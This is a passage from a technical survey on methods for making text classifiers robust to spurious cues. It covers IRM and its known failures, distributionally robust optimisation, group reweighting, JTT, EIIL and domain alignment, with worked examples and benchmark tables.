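Two domains are enough for IRM to rule out a single tag, but they can be too few when there is a second cue. Suppose that every review also ends in an exclamation mark or a full stop, and that this punctuation agrees with the label in 80% of reviews in A and 90% in B, while the tag agrees in 90% in A and 80% in B. Suppose too that the two cues are independent given the label. Each cue alone fails IRM's condition, but the number of cues that indicate "positive" meets it because it is equally informative in both domains. For example, when both cues indicate "positive", 97% of the reviews are positive in each domain.

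A representation of the words and this count satisfies the ideal constraint exactly and has a lower training loss than the words alone, so it is a better solution under IRM's objective. If both cues are right only 10% of the time at deployment, a classifier using this representation has an accuracy of 15%. A third training domain in which both cues were right 70% of the time would show that the combination is not invariant.

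*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general result about this kind of failure. In its model, some features are stable, meaning they depend on the label in the same way in every domain. Others depend on the label in a way that varies by domain, and the classifier sees a mixture of both. All features follow normal distributions, and the number of examples is unlimited. For linear mixtures, IRM recovers the best predictor that uses only stable features if there are more training domains than dimensions of domain-dependent features. Otherwise, its solution relies on domain-dependent features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best stable one.

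The unstable features of real text include product names, formatting, slang, length and writing style. There might easily be hundreds of them, while a dataset of reviews may come from a handful of platforms. Arjovsky and colleagues had a similar theorem, which also requires more domains as the representation grows, but they called it pessimistic because two domains had often sufficed in their experiments. Those experiments had a very simple structure, though, as Colored MNIST has only one unstable feature, colour.

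Rosenfeld and colleagues also examined non-linear mixtures, for which Arjovsky and colleagues had been unable to prove a guarantee. They proved that a predictor exists that almost minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the stable predictor on the training domains, yet makes the same predictions as the ERM solution on nearly all texts from a sufficiently different domain. If the relationship between the unstable features and the label reverses in that domain, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The proof works because a flexible model can follow one rule in the regions that the training data occupy and another everywhere else. It does not show that gradient descent finds such a predictor, but it does mean that a small training penalty does not guarantee good performance in distant domains. The same results apply to variance penalties such as V-REx.

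### What the IRMv1 penalty misses

Arjovsky and colleagues simplified the test for invariance by replacing an arbitrary classifier with a single number. They asked whether some predictors that are not truly invariant might pass the simplified test and also have a low loss. Kamath and colleagues showed that they can, which makes the simplification a more serious weakness than Arjovsky and colleagues expected.

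*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) gives a compact explanation. With cross-entropy, the IRMv1 derivative is zero when

Eₑ[o · (σ(o) − y)] = 0

where o is the score, σ(o) the predicted probability of a positive label, y the label coded as 0 or 1, and Eₑ the average over domain e. The ideal condition requires the prediction errors σ(o) − y to average out to the same value in every domain for each score separately. IRMv1 requires only that one weighted average over all scores is zero. A classifier that is overconfident on some texts and underconfident on others can pass.

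Kamath and colleagues' counterexample has the same form as the running example, with different numbers. The stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, and the shifting feature agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. Labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The table gives each method's prediction when the stable feature indicates +1, and its loss in a new domain where the shifting feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

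| Method | Shifting feature also indicates +1 | Shifting feature indicates −1 | Loss in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the IRMv1 condition imposed exactly | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The simplified condition leads to a predictor that depends more on the unstable feature than the ERM predictor does. Adding domains would not help, because this predictor satisfies the condition in every domain of this type. In this case, however, only confidence is affected. All three predictors have the same sign for every input, so each would get 90% of the labels right in the new domain.

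For squared loss and predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, a short calculation shows that the extra solutions exist only if the stable feature agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. The running example doesn't have them, because its sentiment words agree with the label 80% of the time. Colored MNIST, the standard demonstration, also avoids them because its labels are noisy enough to keep agreement at 75%, and *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) confirms that IRMv1 finds the right predictor there. A sentiment dataset with clean labels, where a good classifier is right 90% or 95% of the time, could well exceed the threshold.

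### Small samples and perfect fits

These arguments assume unlimited data. With finite data, the measured link between a stable feature and the label also varies from domain to domain, which is why Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling. With 100 reviews per domain, the share in which the words agree with the label has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so an exact constraint would rule out the words along with the tag. The tag's 10-point difference between A and B has a standard error of 5 points, so it would be hard to tell from chance. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* finds that IRMv1 approximates IRM poorly when each domain has too little data, even if there are enough domains for the number of cues.

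IRMv1 and V-REx also have little effect when a large model fits the training set almost perfectly. Suppose every review gets a score of 10 in the direction of its correct label. The IRMv1 derivative is then about −0.0005 in each domain, and even with λ = 100,000 the whole penalty adds only about 0.04. The V-REx penalty is negligible too, since both domain losses are practically zero and so is their variance.

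A model can fit its training data perfectly and still rely on the tag. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) suggests that models trained to minimise error quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most examples and memorise the exceptions. A fine-tuned encoder could memorise every training review with a misleading tag, which would bring both penalties close to zero, and still follow the tag on new reviews.

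A model that is too simple may be unable to express the stable relation, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to work better with high-capacity models. However, the penalties are informative only while the model still makes errors in training, and a large encoder fine-tuned on a small dataset may soon stop making them.

### A test on toxic comments

Early tests on text closely followed the design of Colored MNIST. Choe and colleagues added punctuation to SST-2 as a cue and flipped 25% of the labels. Their model represented each sentence as a bag of words, which makes punctuation easy to detect. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues aimed to make the task harder by using a cue that readers have to infer from a comment's meaning.

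The data came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments on news articles that people rated for toxicity. About 450,000 of these are also labelled with the demographic groups they concern. In the full data, about 28% of comments about Black people are rated toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so a classifier could learn to treat the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity.

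For each of four identities, Adragna and colleagues selected comments to form two training domains and a test domain. Half the comments in every domain were toxic, and half mentioned the identity. Mention of the identity agreed with the toxicity label in 80% of comments in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain, as the tag does in the running example. They added no label noise. They encoded each comment with a frozen Sentence-BERT model and classified it with a logistic regression trained with either ERM or IRMv1. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

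| Identity | ERM, training domains | IRMv1, training domains | ERM, test domain | IRMv1, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

The training-domain figures come from held-out comments. IRMv1 improved test accuracy by 5 to 10 points for three of the identities and made no real difference for the fourth. It also narrowed the gap in error rates between comments that mentioned the group and comments that did not. For comments about Black people, the gap fell from 49.6 to 29.8 points, averaged over false positives and false negatives. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier unaffected by the cue could reach about 80% accuracy, so IRMv1 made up only part of the shortfall.

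ERM's test accuracy never fell to the 10% that full reliance on the cue would produce, probably because the identity is hard to read off the sentence vector. When Adragna and colleagues added the identity to the vector as an explicit feature, ERM's test accuracy dropped to between 39% and 47%, while IRMv1's stayed between 55% and 59%. This is good evidence that IRMv1's penalty reduces reliance on the cue.

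They then tried to find out which stable feature IRMv1 was using. They replaced the Sentence-BERT vector with either the sum or the average of the comment's word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. In this test, which again included the identity as an explicit feature, the results differed sharply:

| Word vectors | ERM, training domains | IRMv1, training domains | ERM, test domain | IRMv1, test domain |
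|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

Adragna and colleagues conclude that the stable feature was probably comment length. Length does not make a comment toxic, and it would be of little use on a platform with a tight character limit. It satisfied IRM's condition only because its relation to toxicity happened to be similar in both training domains, which came from the same dataset.

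Word averages surely contain some information about insults, so the 50% scores could instead result from how Adragna and colleagues chose training settings. They used combined accuracy on the training and test domains. Guessing scores 50% on each, for a total of 100%, while ERM's 85% and 12% total 97%. The selection rule may therefore have favoured a penalty so strong that it made the model ignore every feature.

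That rule also means that Adragna and colleagues used labelled data from the test domain. They disclose this, note that the original IRM experiments did the same, and limited the search to 50 settings per method. By the standard of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, neither result is a valid domain generalisation benchmark. The toxicity results show what IRMv1 can do on a small linear classifier when test-domain labels help to choose λ. They provide little evidence about a fully fine-tuned encoder, where memorisation is a greater risk. Adragna and colleagues chose logistic regression partly because they expected simple models to absorb strong cues more readily and so gain more from the penalty.

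### Where the idea went next

Some IRM variants drop the requirement for domain labels and try to infer the domains from the data. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, ZIN, which learns a function that assigns each example a set of weights over possible domains. This would help a company whose reviews arrive without a record of their source. However, Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that IRM is meant to find.

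Other researchers question the goal of invariance itself. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) find that IRM and V-REx learn the wrong relation in a synthetic regression with a hidden confounder.

Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, now describes the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited. He says this is because a class label carries far too few bits of information to determine which mechanism produced it, and because IRM's two-level optimisation problem is so hard to solve that researchers had to rely on approximations such as IRMv1.

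He still defends the principle, but proposes applying it to language models' answers instead of their training loss. The model would list perspectives or irrelevant circumstances that might change its answer to a question, answer once under each, and then extract what the answers have in common. If they had nothing in common, it would abstain. For a review, the circumstances might include the platform it appeared on. A written explanation could also directly show that the model relied on the platform's name, if the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

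Lopez-Paz presents this as a sketch and reports no experiments. He also points out that different prompts to one model are not independent sources. They can expose an answer that depends on the question's wording, but not an error that runs through the model's entire training corpus. To find such errors, he suggests comparing different models, retrieving outside information or running experiments.

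## Distributionally robust optimisation and reweighting

IRM and V-REx compare the training domains to decide which features to drop. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set of distributions that might occur at deployment, and trains the classifier to do as well as possible on the worst of them:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all Q in 𝒬, of E_Q[ℓ(θ)]

Here 𝒬 is the chosen set of distributions, often called the uncertainty set, and E_Q[ℓ(θ)] is the classifier's expected loss on data from the distribution Q. ERM is the special case in which 𝒬 contains only the training distribution. If 𝒬 includes the deployment distribution, the expected loss in deployment is at most the maximum over 𝒬, which is the quantity that training minimises. A small 𝒬 may leave out the deployment distribution, but enlarging it too much makes training account for data that will never occur.

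### A ball around the training data

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take 𝒬 to be every distribution within a fixed distance ρ of the training distribution. One of their distances is the χ²-divergence, ½ · E[(L − 1)²], where L is how many times more frequent an example is under Q than in training and the average runs over the training data. The method needs no domain or group labels. For this distance, the worst-case loss equals

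the minimum over η of √(1 + 2ρ) · √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which an example's loss exceeds the threshold η, or zero if it doesn't. Training therefore concentrates on the examples with the highest losses. Duchi and Namkoong had hidden subpopulations in mind, such as speakers with a minority accent, whose examples a model trained on average loss tends to get wrong.

In the running example, though, a review can be hard because its tag is misleading or because its sentiment words are. The deployment domain is at a distance of 2.2 from the pooled training data. A domain in which the tag behaves as in training but the sentiment words are always wrong is at a distance of only 2.0, so any ball that includes the deployment domain also includes this one. At a radius of about 0.76 or more, the ball contains a distribution in which the two features carry no information at all,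 and the safest classifier gives every review a probability of 50%. At any smaller radius, the classifier follows the tag and scores 10% at deployment. It can never prefer the words, because reviews with misleading words would then have higher losses than reviews with misleading tags, the worst distribution would contain more of them, and the tag would again be the better predictor.

The uncertainty ball treats all distribution shifts of the same size alike, however implausible they are. Defining distance is even harder for a latent variable that nobody has measured.

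### Mixtures of training domains

A second choice of 𝒬 is the set of all mixtures of the training domains. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the domain losses, so it never exceeds the loss in the worst domain. The objective is therefore the larger of the losses in A and B.

As long as the classifier gives the tag a positive weight, its loss is higher in B, where the tag is less reliable. Minimising the maximum loss is therefore the same as training on B alone. The words and the tag each agree with the label in 80% of B's reviews, so both get a weight of 1.39 and cancel out whenever they disagree. If we split these ties evenly, accuracy is 80% in B and 45% at deployment.

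The 45% is the average of the 80% the classifier would score at deployment if it followed the words in every tie and the 10% it would score if it followed the tag. With a finite training set, sampling noise in B would determine which it followed. Adding a third training domain in which the tag was right 70% of the time would lower the tag's weight to 0.85, so the classifier would always follow the words. DRO over domains thus needs at least one training domain in which the cue is weaker than the genuine signal, whereas ideal IRM needs only a difference between domains.

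The worst domain may also be the worst for reasons unrelated to a cue, such as careless labelling, and DRO will still concentrate on it. DRO also does not deal with hidden confounding by itself. Reddy and colleagues observed similar behaviour from group DRO in the synthetic regression where IRM and V-REx learned the wrong relation.

### Mixtures of groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, build the set from groups instead. Their method, group DRO, needs a group label for every training example. The objective is

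minimise over θ: the maximum, over all groups g, of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and the sum runs over those examples. The classifier never receives the group label as an input, so it does not need one at deployment.

In an equal mixture of the running example's four groups, the tag is right half the time and so carries no information, and the best classifier uses only the words. Its loss is 0.50 in every group, so no other mixture gives it a higher loss, which makes it the group DRO solution.

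| Objective | Weights (words, tag) | Highest domain loss | Highest group loss | Accuracy in B | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.39, 1.73 | 0.38 | 1.34 | 80% | 10% |
| DRO over domains A and B | 1.39, 1.39 | 0.37 | 1.12 | 80% | 45% |
| DRO over the four groups | 1.39, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |

All three classifiers have the same accuracy in B, so a test on fresh reviews from B would not tell them apart.

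Group DRO succeeds here because the deployment domain is a mixture of the four training groups, in proportions of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. It does not protect against changes within the groups, such as reviewers on a new platform being more sarcastic. A classifier could still use a cue that the groups do not record, such as punctuation, if it predicted the label within each group. One could also define the uncertainty set by how strongly an omitted variable might act, but that requires further assumptions.

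### The group DRO algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would require a pass over the whole dataset before every update. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight q_g for each group and update it along with the model:

1. Give each of the m groups a weight of 1/m.
2. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q · ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
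4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of ℓ, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.
6. Repeat from step 2. In practice, each step uses a small batch.

Suppose η_q is 0.1 and the model starts at the ERM solution, where the average loss is 1.34 in the two groups with a misleading tag and 0.14 in the other two. After one update for each group, the misleading-tag groups have weights of 26.5% each and the others 23.5%. If the model stayed fixed, ten rounds would bring these weights to about 38% and 12%. But as the model trains, the tag's influence falls and the four losses move closer together. The weights stop shifting once the losses are equal. At the solution, each group has a weight of 25%, although each misleading-tag group makes up only 7.5% of the training data.

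An earlier algorithm for group DRO put all the weight on whichever group currently had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that the error of their method shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, if the loss is convex. This guarantee does not apply to fine-tuning BERT, which is not a convex problem. Their method takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary SGD.

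### Why large models need regularisation

Like IRMv1 and V-REx, group DRO has little effect once a large model fits the training set almost perfectly. All group losses are then close to zero, so the objective has nearly the same value for all such models.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the inference dataset MultiNLI (MNLI). Each example is labelled "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and the cue is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence. They fine-tuned BERT twice, once until it had almost memorised the training set and once with early stopping, after only a few passes over the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

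| | ERM, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Early stopping alone did not help ERM. A model that cannot fit every training example gets some wrong, and with ERM these errors are in the rare groups, where they add little to the average loss. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups, and because the early-stopped model memorises less, its performance on the rare groups carries over to new examples. However, it lowered average test accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

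On two image datasets, a penalty on large parameter values, at least 1,000 times as strong as usual, had much the same effect as early stopping. It did not improve results with BERT. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to be tuned. The extra term makes training concentrate on small groups, which a model memorises more easily. It raised worst-group accuracy on bird photographs from 84.6% to 90.5%, but they did not try it on MultiNLI.

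### Balancing groups instead

In the running example, group DRO ends up weighting all groups equally, so we could simply set equal weights from the start. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of doing this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Group reweighting draws examples from small groups more often. Group subsampling discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. Both have counterparts that balance only the classes and so need no group labels.

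Subsampling can discard most of the training data. The smallest MultiNLI group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 examples, so balancing the six groups leaves 9,126 of 206,175 examples. BERT fine-tuned on this 4% of the data still had a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, slightly above ERM's 67.6% on the full set. Reweighting keeps all the data but can fail when the model memorises the training set, because a large weight has little effect on a loss close to zero. In a synthetic example, Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting worked only with careful early stopping, and they recommend trying subsampling first.

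Fixed weights can substitute for DRO only in some cases. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, some fixed weighting of the data has the DRO solution among its minimisers, but they also give a non-convex example in which no weighting does. On MultiNLI, they found that equal group weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, lower than ERM's 66.4%, because training overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO, by contrast, lowers a group's weight again once its loss has fallen.

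### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing takes even less compute if it is confined to the final layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes DFR. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, describe it as fine-tuning a model with ERM and then retraining its last layer on a small dataset with group labels in which the spurious correlation is broken. The idea is that an encoder trained with ERM already represents the genuine features well, so only the weights on them need correcting.

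Like the frozen-encoder baseline, this method trains only a linear layer, but it uses equal numbers of examples from the four groups. In the running example, the baseline still used the tag, whereas a layer trained on the balanced data gives the tag no weight and scores 80% at deployment. Retraining the last layer could not repair the encoder's representation of sentiment if fine-tuning had damaged it.

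The choice of examples used to train the last layer also matters. An encoder that has memorised the training set may separate those examples perfectly by label, which makes them little help in identifying features that will work on new examples. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the feature extractor on one part of the data and retrains the classifier on another. The procedure compared favourably with group DRO on image and text benchmarks, and it adds only one hyperparameter, the size of the split.

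### Upweighting errors: JTT

The remaining methods try to find the rare groups without group labels on the training set. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the errors of a first model in place of these labels. It fine-tunes a model with ERM for a short time and collects the training examples that the model misclassifies. It then trains a second model on a dataset that contains each of these examples λ times and every other example once. Training of the first model has to stop early because a model that had memorised the data would make no errors on it.

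In the running example, the first model follows the tag, so its errors are the 15% of reviews with a misleading tag. With λ = 5.7, right and wrong tags are equally common after reweighting, and the tag becomes useless. Any λ between about 1.4 and 22.7 is good enough, since the words then outweigh the tag and accuracy at deployment is 80%. Above that range, the second model learns to predict the opposite of the tag, which would happen to score 90% at deployment but only 15% on reviews from A and B.

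JTT can also do worse than plain ERM. If the tag had been right in only 75% of the training reviews, the first model would rely on the words, which are right in 80%, and would misclassify the reviews with misleading words. With λ = 5, the second model would then rely on the tag and score 10% at deployment, where plain ERM would have scored 80%.

On real text, the error set only roughly identifies the rare groups. In MultiNLI, the group on which ERM did worst, neutral pairs with a negation word, makes up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set. The error set contains two thirds of that group, but nearly all of the set consists of other examples that the first model misclassified. In the toxicity dataset CivilComments, the worst group's share rises from 0.9% of the training data to 7.8% of the error set.

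Liu and colleagues compare JTT with DRO based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a limiting case of Duchi and Namkoong's family. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of the examples, those with the highest current losses. JTT selects its examples once, while CVaR DRO reselects them throughout training. To test whether this difference matters, Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set during training on bird photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 passes over the data and 77.1% when they updated it every 10. In the running example, once the second model relies on the words, its errors are the reviews with misleading words, and upweighting those reviews pushes it back towards the tag. The same effect may explain the lower accuracy with more frequent updates.

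### Inferring domains: EIIL

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model to divide the training data into domains. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, normally with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two domains, and adjust these probabilities until the reference model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
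3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred domains, with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model relies only on the tag, the most extreme division puts all reviews with a correct tag in one domain and all those with a misleading tag in the other. The tag is then 100% reliable in one domain and 0% reliable in the other, compared with 90% and 80% in domains A and B. On Colored MNIST, where colour has the same reliabilities as the tag in A and B, IRM reached 68.4% with inferred domains and 65.5% with the original ones, a difference no larger than the spread between runs.

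EIIL shares JTT's weakness. When Creager and colleagues lowered the label noise on Colored MNIST until shape predicted the label better than colour, ERM learned to use shape and did well, while EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every noise level when its reference model used only colour, but building such a model requires knowing the spurious cue.

The CivilComments experiment used a fine-tuned DistilBERT and a faster way of dividing the data. The two inferred domains were the reference model's errors and its correct predictions, the same two sets that JTT uses. Group DRO then set the balance between them, which removes the need to choose λ. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% with ERM to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with true group labels.

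### Zhou and Zhu's causal reweighting

Zhou and Zhu combine error-based weights with last-layer retraining and add a term based on causal theory. Their method, CCR, works in two stages:

1. Fine-tune BERT with an extra layer that produces 128 or 150 features, and penalise correlations between these features so that each one carries separate information.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer. Within each class, separate the training examples that the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and weight each set by the inverse of its share. Retrain the last layer on the weighted data, with a further term that rewards reliance on features judged to be causal.

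The weighting is a form of inverse propensity weighting, which corrects for some kinds of example being more likely than others to enter the dataset. If the two sets match the real groups, the weighted loss is the same as the loss on a dataset with balanced groups. Zhou and Zhu show that JTT's weights are a variant of the same formula. In the running example, CCR's weights correspond, without any tuning, to λ = 5.7, the value at which the tag carries no information.

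The causal term estimates each feature's "probability of necessity and sufficiency", a quantity from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Here it is the probability that the prediction is correct with the feature and would be incorrect without it. The standard lower bound is the drop in the correct label's probability when the feature is removed. (Zhou and Zhu's printed formula subtracts the probability of a wrong label instead. This is presumably a slip, as it would give high scores to features that make no difference.)

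This quantity describes what causes the model's output, which may differ from what causes the label. For example, the ERM solution might give a review's correct label a probability of 96% because the words and the tag both support it. If removing the tag lowers the probability to 80% and removing the words lowers it only to 85%, the tag is the more causal feature by this measure. The term can help only if the weighting has already reduced the model's reliance on the cue.

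An ablation on Yelp reviews is consistent with this. A language model had rewritten the low-rated reviews in Hemingway's style and the high-rated ones in Shakespeare's, so style was a cue to the rating. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 85.0%. It rose to 85.8% with the causal term alone, 86.6% with only the penalty on correlated features, and 88.7% with the full method. Replacing Zhou and Zhu's weights with those from another error-based method gave 89.2%. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

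### Results on MultiNLI and CivilComments

The table lists worst-group accuracies for the two standard text benchmarks. The single scores for ERM, CVaR DRO, JTT and group DRO come from Liu and colleagues, EIIL's from Creager and colleagues, and the rest from Zhou and Zhu. AFR, a method from 2023, retrains the last layer on data weighted towards examples the model did badly on. The last two columns give averages over five runs by Idrissi and colleagues, with standard deviations. All models are BERT except EIIL's, which is DistilBERT.

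| Method | Group labels for training | MultiNLI, single score | CivilComments, single score | MultiNLI, five runs | CivilComments, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 67.9% | 57.4% | 67.6 ± 1.2% | 61.3 ± 2.0% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 68.0% | 60.5% | – | – |
| Class reweighting | No | – | – | 68.0 ± 1.9% | 67.5 ± 0.6% |
| Class subsampling | No | – | – | 64.9 ± 1.4% | 51.2 ± 3.0% |
| JTT | No | 72.6% | 69.3% | 67.5 ± 1.9% | 67.8 ± 1.6% |
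| EIIL | No | – | 67.0% | – | – |
| AFR | No | 73.4% | 68.7% | – | – |
| CCR (Zhou and Zhu) | No | 75.2% | 70.7% | – | – |
| DFR | Yes, on a small set | 74.7% | 70.1% | – | – |
| Group reweighting | Yes | – | – | 69.6 ± 1.0% | 72.0 ± 1.9% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | – | – | 68.9 ± 0.8% | 71.8 ± 1.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 77.7% | 69.9% | 78.0 ± 0.7% | 69.9 ± 1.2% |

Group DRO, the oldest of the specialised methods, still has the highest score on MultiNLI, and the result held up in the five repeated runs. The cue, a negation word in the second sentence, appears in only 7% of the training pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this rarity helps explain Group DRO's lead over simple balancing.

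Liu and colleagues reported that JTT improved on ERM by almost 5 points on MultiNLI, but Idrissi and colleagues found no improvement. This is a reason for caution about AFR and CCR, whose scores on this dataset are only a few points higher than JTT's original one. CCR has the best single score among methods without group labels. If repeated runs confirmed that score, CCR would come within 3 points of group DRO with much less labelling.

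On CivilComments, the better methods all score between 67% and 72%. Much of the improvement over ERM may have little to do with the cue. Toxic comments are rare in the training data, so ERM tends to miss all kinds of them. Class reweighting corrects this without using demographic group information, and it did as well as JTT.

Both benchmarks draw their training and test examples from the same source, and every group in the test set also appears in training. These scores therefore measure robustness to a change in the mix of known groups. They are weaker evidence of robustness on a new platform, which may have new topics, a new style and unlabelled cues.

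### Group labels for choosing settings

The methods listed as needing no group labels for training still used them for tuning. Liu, Idrissi, Creager and their colleagues all chose settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes and λ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across two image and two text datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. JTT's fell by 20 points, to below ERM's.

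The reason is the same as for α in WiSE-FT and the penalty strength in IRMv1. In the running example, choosing λ for JTT by average accuracy on held-out reviews from A and B would favour a value below 1.4, at which the classifier still relies mainly on the tag.

The labelled validation set can be small. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on 119 validation images of birds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, about the same as with ten times as many images. They did not repeat this test on text. Labelling a hundred or so reviews would take little work, but the labeller would still need to know the cue.

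## Aligning representations and editing the training text

Group DRO and similar methods reweight training examples. Feature alignment removes information from the representation, and counterfactual augmentation adds edited texts in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

### Making the domains indistinguishable

Alignment methods train the encoder so that representations from different domains follow the same distribution. The aim is to leave the classifier nothing domain-specific to rely on.

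Domain-adversarial training (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues introduced, adds a second classifier that predicts each text's domain from its representation. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of reviews from every training domain and compute their representations.
2. Compute the loss of the label classifier and the loss of the domain classifier.
3. Update each of the two classifiers to lower its own loss.
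4. Update the encoder to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

Step 4 usually uses a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. This layer leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient sent back to the encoder by −λ in the backward pass.

CORAL and MMD need no second classifier. CORAL computes the covariance matrix of the representation in each domain and penalises the squared differences between the matrices. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions:

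MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 · E[k(u, v)]

Here u and u′ are independent draws from P, v and v′ are independent draws from Q, and k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. With the common Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if P and Q are identical.

In their basic form, these measures ignore the sentiment labels, which is a problem in the running example. Half the reviews in each domain have the "Amazon" tag and half have positive words, so each feature on its own has the same distribution in A and B. Only their combination differs. The words and tag indicate the same label slightly more often in A than in B, so even the best domain classifier would be right only 53% of the time.

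| Representation | Same distribution in A and B | Same distribution within each label | Training loss | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tag | No | No | 0.32 | 10% |
| Tag only | Yes | No | 0.42 | 10% |
| Words only | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 80% |

Exact alignment rules out the first row. Of the other two, the tag has the lower training loss, so the method keeps it and discards the sentiment words. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) argues more generally that many domain generalisation methods ignore the correlation between domain and label, and in the worst case enforce the wrong kind of invariance. Alignment can also remove information about the label if a hidden confounder makes positive reviews more common in one domain than another.

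Class-conditional alignment compares positive reviews in A with positive reviews in B, and negative with negative. This rules out the tag, because its reliability differs between A and B, but not the words.

### Removing topics from a native-language classifier

The second classifier can also predict something other than the domain. *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) uses one to remove topic information from a model that identifies an author's native language from English text. The model is meant to learn habits of style, such as unusual prepositions, but it can do well by associating mentions of Stockholm with Swedish authors.

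One of Kumar and colleagues' datasets has about 260,000 training posts from Reddit, each written by someone with one of ten native languages. The training posts come from forums about Europe, and the out-of-domain test posts from other forums. A plain classifier built on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 52.5% on new posts from the European forums and 25.7% on posts from the others. When they masked the 20 words most strongly tied to each language, nearly all of them geographical, these scores fell to 32.8% and 21.0%.

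Nobody had labelled the posts by topic, so the researchers built a substitute. For every word and language, they computed how over-represented the word was among that language's authors, and then combined the scores of a text's words into a probability distribution over the languages. This distribution served as the text's "topic". Training then alternated between two tasks:

1. Train the encoder and label classifier in the usual way until they converge.
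2. Freeze the encoder and train a new adversary, a network that predicts the topic distribution from the representation.
3. Freeze the adversaries. Update the encoder and label classifier so that the label loss stays low while a randomly chosen adversary's output moves towards a uniform distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

With only one adversary, step 3 appeared to work, but retraining the adversary recovered the topics because the encoder had stored them in a different form. Keeping a pool of adversaries made it harder for the encoder to preserve the topics this way.

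The second dataset, TOEFL17, contains essays written in response to eight prompts by learners from eleven native-language backgrounds. Kumar and colleagues held out each prompt in turn and averaged the results.

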